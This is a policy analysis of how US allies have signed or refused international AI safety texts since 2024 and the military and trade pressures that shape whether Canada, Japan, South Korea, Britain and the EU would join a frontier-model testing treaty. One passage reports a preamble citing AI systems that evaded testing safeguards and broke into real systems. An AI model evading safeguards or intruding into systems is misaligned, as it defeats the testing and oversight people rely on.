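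Under a testing treaty, an American threat to withhold models would have much the same effect as an ally's own enforcement. Canada, for example, would enforce the treaty by keeping untested American models out of its market. Whether Canada blocked the models or Washington withheld them, Canadians would lose access and the developers would lose their Canadian customers. Washington could go further by withholding older models, cloud services or chips, but each step would cost American companies more sales. The threat would work best against governments that ratified the treaty while hoping never to enforce it, because an ally already prepared to refuse a model would have less to fear from losing it.

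## What the allies have signed on AI since 2024

Three months after Washington forced the withdrawal of two American models, the leaders of Canada and Germany publicly called for mandatory testing of every frontier model. Their call is one of several joint texts and votes on AI since 2024. Washington's main allies have nearly always joined the texts it accepted and have split over those it refused.

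In the table, "yes" means a government signed or endorsed the text. The Call for Control and the Paris Call are still open to new signatories, so their entries show who had signed at launch. A dash means there was nothing to sign or the EU had no vote.

| Text or vote | US | Japan | South Korea | Canada | Britain | France | Germany | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration on AI safety, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
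| Council of Europe convention on AI, from September 2024 | Signed | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | Through the EU | Through the EU | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI principles, February 2026 | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| UN vote on its scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | Not against | Not against | Not against | Not against | Not against | Not against | – |
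| New Delhi summit statement, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Commission only |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons talks, November 2026 | Against binding limits | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Washington refused to sign four of these texts. Canada signed all four, France and Germany three each, South Korea two and Britain one. Japan signed one, or two if it endorsed the military principles.

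### Texts that Washington accepted

Only the Council of Europe convention is a treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, then under Joe Biden, signed that day with Britain and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, after Trump returned to office.

The convention would hardly affect frontier developers. Its duties fall mainly on public bodies and companies acting for them. For other companies, each member can choose between applying those duties and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems before their release, which is when outside evaluators would examine them under a testing treaty.

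American negotiators had pressed for this leeway over private companies, so the allies' signatures show only that they will sign a binding AI treaty whose terms Washington helped to write. The United States has not ratified it. An ally that ratified it now would go further than Washington, but it could cite the American signature.

The New Delhi statement is even weaker. Representatives of 86 countries, including the United States and China, called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI and listed voluntary projects such as research cooperation, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026). At the same summit, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any form of global governance for AI. Washington evidently thought it could sign the statement and still oppose international rules.

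The G7 also avoided frontier safety when its leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. None mentioned the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, although G7 members had updated it a month earlier.

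The talks at Évian produced an idea that might suit cautious allies better than a treaty. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a forum in which democracies would work on AI safety standards under American leadership. He said creating standards could help ensure "continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). An ally in such a forum would get some influence over testing and a stronger case for access to American AI, without opposing Washington.

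Some governments have joined both American initiatives and texts that Washington refused. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, and less than three months later their leaders signed the call for mandatory testing. The draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" was already public by then, so they either did not think it covered AI safety or did not take it very seriously.

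### Texts that Washington refused before September 2026

About 60 governments signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, and the United States did not sign. Britain also refused, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

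Japan and South Korea signed the Paris statement three weeks into Trump's second term, so their absence from later texts does not come from a fixed rule against signing without the United States. The Paris statement was easier to sign than the texts of autumn 2026, however, because its goals were for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical, and it included no proposal to regulate American companies.

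A year later the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI. According to press reports, the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. In 2016, after an American request, 38 states, including most US allies, voted against opening talks on a nuclear ban. The allies may have ignored a similar request in 2026, or Washington may have made little effort because the panel has no power over anyone.

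The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first AI forum to include all 193 UN members. Tanner and colleagues say that the report contains no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about growth and adoption. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions.

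In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, as the top priority. Most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking was discouraging for allies that want a safety treaty with many members. A coalition that needed India or other populous countries would probably have to offer them access to AI as well as protection from its risks.

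South Korea's conduct on military AI is more surprising. It co-hosted the first summit on the subject with the Netherlands (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) and hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, where about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action". The United States did not sign at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to press reports, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed that summit's principles, including South Korea, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands.

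South Korea endorsed principles for military AI that the United States would not, even though an American general would command South Korean troops in a war. South Korea had helped found the summits that produced the principles, so withdrawing would have been awkward, and the principles are not binding. Even so, its endorsement is evidence against the idea that an ally that relies heavily on US protection avoids any defence text that Washington rejects.

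### How the September call came about

The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* came from the leaders of two small NATO members, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland. Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, to ask him to join, and Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported the exchange in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*.

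Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Emmanuel Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, and Macron's government had asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security.

Leaders and aides told Zeff and colleagues that they saw the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving its share prices and growth. Støre summarized Trump's position as "the only thing that matters is beating China". These governments acted because they expected Washington to do nothing.

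Støre and Stubb published the call on 21 September, the day before Trump's UN speech. After a preamble about AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and broken into real systems, the signatories made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
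2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

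None of these demands commits a signatory to specific action. Only a law can make testing mandatory, but the signatories address that demand to companies and do not promise to pass such a law. The third demand comes closest to a capability-limit treaty because it refers to capability thresholds, but it says only that states would meet if a threshold were crossed, not that anyone would have to stop.

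*Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the proposed institution resembles one that Anthropic had suggested. The allies were therefore asking for something similar to what at least one leading American developer wanted.

### Who signed it and who did not

The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission when the Dutch government published the call a day later. Another country may have joined overnight, or the higher figure may count Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed.

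Twelve of the 20 countries at the launch are US treaty allies. Eleven belong to NATO: Norway, Finland, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Turkey. The twelfth is Australia. The other eight are Bahrain, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

Dependence on American protection does not explain this list well. Estonia and Latvia border Russia and had just left the landmine treaty because they felt threatened, yet both signed the call. Poland and Lithuania left the treaty for the same reason but did not sign. Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Italy all host American nuclear bombs, but only Germany and the Netherlands signed.

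Dependence on American technology does not explain it either. The Emirates need Washington's permission to import American chips, but their foreign minister signed anyway, which suggests that they expected signing to do them little harm.

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the launch list, and South Korea was not on it either. Some of these absences did not mean opposition to international rules. China did not sign, although it accepts the idea of international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

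France was the most puzzling absentee, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted at once. Macron had been discussing AI rules with Carney, and in a speech at the UN a day after the launch, he called for common rules and a shared open-source model. He would not have made that speech if he had been trying to please Trump. He may have preferred to lead his own initiative, which he did seven weeks later.

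Britain had a diplomatic reason to wait. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was due to meet Trump on 22 September for the first time since taking office. Burnham told reporters that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker" of a global agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Signing a text that Trump was about to attack would have made that role harder, though a wish to avoid a quarrel with him would also have led Burnham to wait.

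### The Paris Call

Macron held his own meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, with about 50 participants, many of them by video. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were the first governments to sign the resulting declaration. All except France had also signed in September. The other 15 countries in the September launch, including Germany, Australia and Spain, did not sign the November declaration at first.

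US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting but did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google and Meta did not sign either. Bessent's presence suggests that Washington did not see the project as hostile, at least in this voluntary form.

The Paris text goes further than the September call because its signatories make promises of their own. Their common framework for evaluating models will focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI, and they promise a public repository for results such as those of stress tests. Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies committed to allowing some independent testing, giving early warnings and shutting systems down when something goes wrong.

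Nichols points out that nobody has explained how these promises will be enforced. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. A company could therefore let outsiders test a model, as promised, and then release it regardless of what they found.

The signatories commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" and to independent third-party evaluation overseen by those authorities, according to the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They do not propose an international inspectorate, the feature of a testing treaty that Washington would be most likely to oppose.

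Much of the technical work would go through an existing network of national AI testing bodies, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Governments that have not signed the declaration could still help design the tests. This makes it easier for Japan to stay out without losing its influence, so it is harder to infer its view of the tests from its absence.

Sakana AI of Japan, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Synthesia of Britain and Domyn of Italy all signed, although their governments did not. Pressure from these developers is therefore unlikely to have kept their governments from signing.

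France and Canada published different versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on the same day. In the version on the Élysée's page, participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian page leaves out verification. In a treaty, governments would have argued at length over that word, because it would decide whether outsiders could check a member's claims.

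### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham said that humans must always remain in control of AI and announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Apart from beneficial uses, the September call covers roughly the same subjects, but Britain did not sign it.

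The difference is the forum, the G20, which includes the United States and China and normally works by consensus, so Washington could weaken or block the compact. A compact that both powers joined would be worth much more than one without them, but the G20's recent experience with contested texts suggests it would also be vague. If Trump refused, Britain would have to drop the plan or offer it to whoever would sign, as Canada did with the landmine treaty in 1997.

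Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Britain is therefore putting off its own binding rules until it has an international agreement, which Washington can delay.

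### The autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are the only area of AI in which the allies have taken part in long negotiations over binding rules. The latest round, in Geneva, ended on 21 November without a treaty because the United States, Russia and others had reservations about binding limits, according to News On Japan's *International Treaty to Regulate AI Weapons Fails to Reach Agreement*. In principle, all 128 participating countries had to agree before a text could be adopted.

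Because the rule let the United States and Russia prevent a treaty by themselves, no ally had to say whether it would join one that Washington opposed. The participants agreed to continue for another two years, which postpones the question again.

Supporters of a ban could leave the forum and write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did. That treaty would give allies a harder choice than a testing treaty would, because it would cover weapons they might use alongside American forces. If an ally joined anyway, that would be strong evidence that Washington's opposition can be overcome on AI. A refusal would be weaker evidence that it can't, since the ally might just want the weapons.

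### How much a signature reveals

No government seems to have lost American chips, models or military support for signing the September call or the Paris Call. That is partly because the texts require nothing that would hurt an American company, so Washington has had no reason to retaliate.

Signing a declaration is weak evidence that a government would ratify a treaty over American objections if signing has no consequences. In an example with invented figures, half the allies would ratify a testing treaty over American objections and half would not. Of the willing governments, 90% sign declarations, and so do 60% of the unwilling ones, because signing has no consequences for them. A signature then raises the chance that a government is willing from 50% to only 60%, while not signing lowers it to 20%.

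On those figures, a missing signature is stronger evidence than a signature, but only if willing governments have few other reasons to stay out. If 40% of them stay out to lead a rival initiative or to mediate, they sign as often as unwilling governments do, and the list of signatories is no evidence of which governments are willing.

Rivalry explains France's position well, and Britain has said it wants to mediate. Neither explanation fits Japan or South Korea as easily, so their absence from both autumn texts is a somewhat better sign of caution. They did sign the 2025 Paris statement, which had milder demands. This suggests that they react to what a text would require of American companies, not just to whether Washington has signed it.

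Canada has the most consistent record of signing AI agreements, but that record is hard to reconcile with how quickly it withdrew its digital services tax in 2025, when its trade talks with the United States were at risk. Canada signs readily when signing has no consequences, so a better test of its commitment is whether it keeps the promises it made in Paris, for example by publishing evaluations that embarrass an American developer.

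### Binding duties on frontier AI

No ally has accepted a treaty duty on frontier AI that Washington opposed, since the only treaty in the record has an American signature.

The closest parallel to an AI treaty that Washington opposes is the EU AI Act, a law that requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These duties apply to American companies that sell in the EU, and the Trump administration has attacked European regulation of American technology since early 2025.

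The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so its governments did not pass it over his opposition. They have kept it in force since, and the Commission's power to impose fines began on schedule in August 2026. Keeping a contested law is easier than passing a new one, but the Act still imposes binding rules on frontier AI that Washington dislikes, and it applies in all 27 member states.

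Tanner and colleagues report that the EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. It did so under pressure from its own industry as well as from Washington, and it needed no outside government's consent. If the same rules had been in a treaty, the EU would have had to persuade the other members to agree to a delay or else break its word. This constraint makes a treaty more valuable to the other members, but it also gives a government that expects American pressure a reason to prefer its own law.

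South Korea has also taken this route. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models, including foreign ones, though the government has delayed fines for at least a year. South Korea signed neither of the autumn texts, but it is more willing to regulate frontier AI than its signatures suggest.

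## How the constraint differs in Japan, South Korea, Canada and Europe

Japan, South Korea, Canada and Europe would face different risks if they joined an AI treaty that Washington opposes. Japan and South Korea need American forces to deter nuclear-armed neighbours. Canada faces little direct military danger, but it sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. The EU sends a much smaller share there, and it already regulates frontier models.

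| Ally | Main military threat | US troops, 2025 | Goods exports to the US as a share of GDP, 2024 | AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | China, North Korea | About 55,000 | 3–4% | Light, no fines |
| South Korea | North Korea | About 28,500 | About 7% | Binding, small fines, not yet enforced |
| Canada | Little direct threat | Very few | About 18% | General AI bill lapsed in 2025 |
| EU | Russia | About 65,000 | About 3% | Binding, large fines |
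| France | Russia, at a distance | Almost none | Under 2% | EU law |
| Poland | Russia | About 10,000 | Under 2% | EU law |
| Britain | Russia, at a distance | About 10,000 | About 2% | No general law |

These figures are rounded, and troop numbers change as units rotate. If a new American penalty cut each ally's exports to the United States by a tenth, Canada would lose sales worth about 1.8% of its GDP, South Korea about 0.7%, and Japan and the EU less than 0.4% each. A threat to withdraw troops, however, would alarm South Korea and matter little to Canada.

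### Japan

Japan has three nuclear-armed neighbours (China, North Korea and Russia), and the United States is its only treaty ally. It is developing a fighter jet with Britain and Italy and has drawn closer to Australia, but none of these countries could replace the American nuclear umbrella.

Japan's need for American protection has grown since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in parliament that Japanese forces might respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Relations with Beijing then worsened sharply, and China restricted exports to Japan, including rare earths, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi voices support for ICC, rule of law in 1st U.N. speech*.

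Takaichi met Trump in New York on 22 September 2026, two days before his meeting with Xi Jinping. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), she explained Japan's position to him, and her government considered the reaffirmed coordination on China a success. In Snyder's terms, an ally has good reason to fear abandonment when its protector is about to bargain with its main adversary. The timing therefore gave Takaichi a reason not to sign a call for AI controls that Trump was attacking.

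Takaichi's response to the American sanctions on Tomoko Akane, the International Criminal Court's Japanese president, helps show how far Japan will go in opposing Washington. She first called the sanctions "very unfortunate" and later said they were incompatible with Japan's position. Japan Today reports that she backed the court at the UN without criticising the United States. Three weeks later, after Washington sanctioned the court itself, Japan joined seven other governments in saying that they strongly disagreed. Japan was blunter alongside other governments than it had been alone, though the sanctions on the court were also more drastic.

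Economic promises add to the pressure on Japan. In 2025 it pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States, about an eighth of its annual GDP, in return for lower tariffs. Under the agreement, Washington chooses the projects after consulting Tokyo and may raise tariffs again if Japan declines to fund them.

Japan's AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, is mainly meant to promote the technology. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but it cannot fine them. To ratify a testing treaty, Japan would have to pass a much stricter law that applied mostly to American developers.

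If Japan joined the treaty, it would still have to respect its 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States. Under that agreement, neither country may demand source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software, although regulators may ask for them in a specific investigation or examination. Evaluators could test a model by sending it questions without seeing its source code, but they might need the code to look inside the model. In that case, American lawyers could argue that a rule covering every new model was not a "specific" examination.

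Japan does acknowledge the risks. In November, Takaichi told the French-hosted meeting in Paris by video link that advanced AI posed new dangers, including loss of control, and that international cooperation was essential (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). She did not sign the closing document (Ziegler, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, 2026).

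Japan prefers to work through arrangements that it helped create and that Washington has accepted. At the UN, Takaichi pointed to the G7's Hiroshima process and said that Japan would host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity" (Jahangir and Hendrix 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Japan would need the United States, the largest AI power, to attend, which gives it another reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Hosting could also make Japan a useful mediator, a role Britain hopes to play too.

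### South Korea

South Korea depends on American protection at least as much as Japan does. North Korea's artillery can reach Seoul. In December 2025 Congress restricted the use of that year's defence budget for cutting American forces in South Korea below 28,500, which made a sudden withdrawal harder but did not rule one out.

President Lee Jae Myung also has to keep on good terms with Trump because he wants the United States to restart talks with North Korea. He told the UN on 22 September that Trump's decision had created a chance of change, and that South Korea would help to restart the talks. He wants North Korea first to stop expanding its nuclear and missile forces, then to reduce them and eventually to give them up, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

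South Korea is also the ally that has most clearly negotiated digital rules and defence together. In November 2025, after months of tariff negotiations, South Korea and the United States published a joint fact sheet. The United States lowered its tariffs on South Korean goods to 15%, reaffirmed its nuclear protection and supported South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea promised to invest $350 billion, nearly a fifth of its annual GDP, and to spend more on defence. It also promised that its laws on digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or put "unnecessary barriers" in their way.

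The fact sheet is documentary evidence that Washington negotiates with South Korea over digital rules and defence together. No such evidence exists for most other allies. The fact sheet is not a treaty, and it does not make American protection conditional on digital rules. But an official in Seoul who wanted to join an AI testing treaty would have to consider whether Washington would call the tests an unnecessary barrier, and whether the rest of the deal would then be in doubt.

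Trump has also made the threat more directly. On 25 August 2025, the day Lee visited the White House, he warned that every country with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory would face higher tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. In January 2026 he threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods to 25% because the country's parliament had not yet passed the legislation the investment deal required.

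Even so, South Korea has a binding AI law, so a testing treaty would add fewer new obligations there than in Japan. The AI Basic Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. The largest foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible to a frontier developer. This may be why the law has caused less friction with Washington than South Korea's plans to regulate online platforms.

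Lee's statements on AI are mostly about economic opportunity and access. In July 2026 he visited San Francisco to promote investment and cooperation with technology companies, and said AI could turn South Korea from a follower into a global leader, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). At the UN he proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which people would share the benefits of AI through health care, social security and housing. Jahangir and Hendrix also report that he wants a Global AI Hub so that no country is left out.

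Lee made an argument at the UN that supporters of a treaty could borrow. Speaking about blocked shipping lanes and energy supplies, he said that countries could not wait until everyone agreed on one solution, and that those able and willing to act should start first, in what he called a coalition of constructive contributors. He added that he did not want a new exclusive group, iNews24 reports. The same reasoning would support an AI testing treaty open to all countries, including the United States, but Lee did not apply it to AI.

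### Canada

Canada has much less reason than Japan to fear that the United States will not come to its aid, because its security depends more on geography than on American promises. An attacker would have to cross an ocean or the Arctic, and the United States could hardly leave Canadian airspace undefended without exposing itself. The two countries guard that airspace together through NORAD, a joint command created during the Cold War.

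Some American officials have nonetheless tried to use defence as leverage. In January 2026 the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, said NORAD would have to change if Canada did not go ahead with buying American F-35 fighters. But he was talking about military equipment, and changing NORAD would weaken American defences too. The more unusual problem for Canada is that Trump has repeatedly said it should become part of the United States.

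Trade is Canada's main constraint. In 2025 most Canadian goods still entered the United States free of tariffs under the North American trade agreement, so Canada had a lot of access left to lose. The agreement was due for review in July 2026. If any of the three governments does not agree to extend it, the reviews recur every year until it expires in 2036. Any of them can also leave on six months' notice. The agreement contains the same rule on source code as Japan's agreement with the United States, so Washington could dispute Canadian AI tests under a treaty that Canada badly needs.

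Canada's retreat over its digital services tax fits this exposure. Canada also learned that annoying Trump on one subject can bring threats on another. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Carney urged middle powers to act together, saying that countries not at the table are "on the menu". Within days, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China.

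Carney still campaigns for AI rules, and signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. But Canada has little AI law of its own for other countries to adopt. Its general AI bill lapsed when parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Evan Solomon, whom Carney later put in charge of AI, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation. Canada's AI safety institute could carry out tests under a treaty, but parliament would first have to pass a law requiring developers to submit to them.

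Carney is responding to Canada's trade exposure by building ties with Europe. On 30 October 2026, at a summit in Montréal, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future". In a joint statement, they promised to bring their standards closer through their existing trade agreement, build supply chains together and work jointly on the infrastructure behind AI, including "trusted and sovereign" cloud and computing services. They also plan to cooperate more closely on defence, with Canada taking a larger part in EU military missions.

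In September the EU invited Canada to become its first "associate member". Carney welcomed the invitation but ruled out full membership or giving up sovereignty, according to Euronews' *Carney hails EU-Canada alliance but draws lines on membership and sovereignty* (2026).

The alliance could help Canada join an AI treaty in two ways. Common standards would let Canadian and European evaluators accept each other's tests, so an American developer would lose more by skipping Canada. Canadian companies would also have other suppliers if Washington restricted cloud services.

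It would do much less about tariffs. The EU buys only about a twentieth of Canada's goods exports. If Canada lost a tenth of its sales to the United States, its exports to the EU would have to more than double to make up the difference. The EU's legal tool against economic pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, is designed for cases where a foreign government tries to coerce the EU or a member state, which leaves out Canada. Canada and the EU would need a more binding agreement than a joint statement for joint retaliation to protect Canada.

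### The European Union

The EU would find it easier to join a testing treaty than Japan, South Korea or Canada would, because European law already includes much of what the treaty would require. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a frontier model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

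Washington already objects to European digital rules, so Europe might not worsen the dispute much by ratifying a treaty with the same rules. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who championed the EU's law on online platforms, and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation from entering the United States. The EU kept the law despite the bans.

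Washington might react more strongly to a treaty than to the AI Act. The Act is a nuisance to American developers only in Europe, but a treaty that spread the same duties to Canada, Australia and Kenya would look much more like the global scheme that Trump rejects.

EU members can also bargain over trade as a bloc, which Canada and Japan cannot do. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had sent soldiers to Greenland. EU governments discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American goods, and he dropped the threat within days. He may have done so because of falling share prices and his talks with NATO's secretary-general on Arctic security rather than the prospect of retaliation, but no EU member had to face the threat alone.

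Joining as a bloc would matter even more for the treaty itself. Where a treaty overlaps with EU law, the EU can often join on behalf of all its members, as it did when it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. Governments would then approve it by qualified majority, so no member could veto it. A qualified majority takes 15 of the 27 members with at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament would also have to consent.

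The EU does not legislate on national defence, so a treaty that covered armed forces would probably need every member's ratification as well as the EU's. Members also often insist on ratifying treaties alongside the EU even when lawyers disagree about whether they must. Leaving aside Washington's reaction, the easiest treaty for the EU to join would therefore be a narrow one on testing that exempted armed forces.

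### France and the states near Russia

France relies on the United States less than any other ally discussed here. It has about 290 nuclear warheads, hosts almost no American troops and sells little of its output to American customers. In 2025 Macron offered to discuss whether the French arsenal could help protect other European countries. If France ever made that a firm promise, a country such as Germany would have its first real alternative to American nuclear protection, although the French arsenal is a small fraction of the size of the American one.

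France's independence from Washington does not make it eager for strict AI rules. Its government lobbied to weaken the AI Act and wants to build a shared frontier model, so it would judge a treaty partly by what it required of Mistral. France might also be unable to ratify a treaty alone if the EU had sole authority over the subject. Its freedom from American pressure would then matter mainly inside the EU, where it could argue for joining without worrying much about its own defence.

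The countries near Russia are in the opposite position. Poland hosts about 10,000 American troops and wants more. In October 2025 Washington said it would not replace a brigade leaving Romania, so these governments have recently seen American forces go home. Yet Finland launched the September call, and Estonia and Latvia signed it. Finland has a large army of its own, with a wartime strength of about 280,000, but Estonia and Latvia would depend heavily on allies in a war. Their signatures suggest that they did not expect Trump to link a declaration on AI to the defence of the Baltic.

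Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states might be less confident about a treaty, but the EU procedure would spare them from deciding alone. They also could not easily stop it. Together they have about 14% of the EU's population, while opponents need more than 35%, or 13 governments, to block a decision. They would fall short even with Italy. This could suit a nervous government, because it could tell Washington that it had been outvoted.

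Turkey, a NATO member outside the EU, has asked for a treaty more openly than most US allies have. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the General Assembly in September that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and called for a UN convention. He was asking for negotiations that would include the United States, so his speech is weak evidence that Turkey would join a treaty without it.

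### Britain

Britain, like France, has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but it relies more on the United States for its weapons. Its nuclear missiles come from a pool it shares with the United States, and American companies help maintain them. Britain can fire them without American permission but would struggle to keep them working for decades without American help.

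Britain also hosts about 10,000 American military personnel, which carries a risk. In October 2026 Burnham told MPs that an incident at RAF Fairford, an air base used by American forces, had very probably been coordinated in Iran (Burnham 2026, *PM statement to the House of Commons*). The United States had been at war with Iran that year, so the incident is a small example of what Snyder called entrapment.

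British governments have mostly tried to protect their relationship with the US by being accommodating about technology. In July 2025 Peter Mandelson, then ambassador to Washington, said that Britain could regulate technology in a "friendly way" because it had left the EU, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025). Later that month he advised the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to use Trump's visit to Scotland to praise the president's main tax and spending law and press for a technology deal. His advice became public in November 2026, according to Cole (2026), *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show*.

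Britain got the deal that September, but it has since stalled. Kirkwood notes that under the deal the two governments were to align their AI policies and develop AI standards together, among other things. Britain would abandon that plan if it joined a treaty against American wishes, but if it stayed out, it would give up influence elsewhere for a deal that has so far delivered little.

Burnham faced the same choice when he took office in July 2026. Les Commons, in *US Tariffs Early Test For UK's Burnham*, described American tariffs as an early test of whether he would keep trying to placate Trump, as Starmer had. Days before he became prime minister, British diplomats had sought to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

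Despite the reassurance, PoliticsHome's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026) reports that US diplomats rebuked British officials over the Online Safety Act at a confidential meeting in the American embassy on 14 September. The act makes platforms remove illegal content and protect children. The diplomats also objected to plans to ban under-16s from social media. If Washington complains about rules for social media, British officials have little reason to expect it to accept mandatory tests of frontier models quietly.

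A week later Burnham went to New York, where he planned to ask Trump for air-defence missiles for Ukraine and hoped to avoid criticism of Britain's ban on trade with Israeli settlements, according to ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026). That evening he told the General Assembly that elected governments must take the fundamental decisions about AI. In the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards, as Stan reported in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

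*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a partnership that will connect the British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the American Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The partnership is meant to give both forces AI and autonomous systems they can use together, and to protect British infrastructure, including sea lanes and airspace. It builds on AUKUS, the defence agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States, under which a British undersea drone recently fired an American torpedo.

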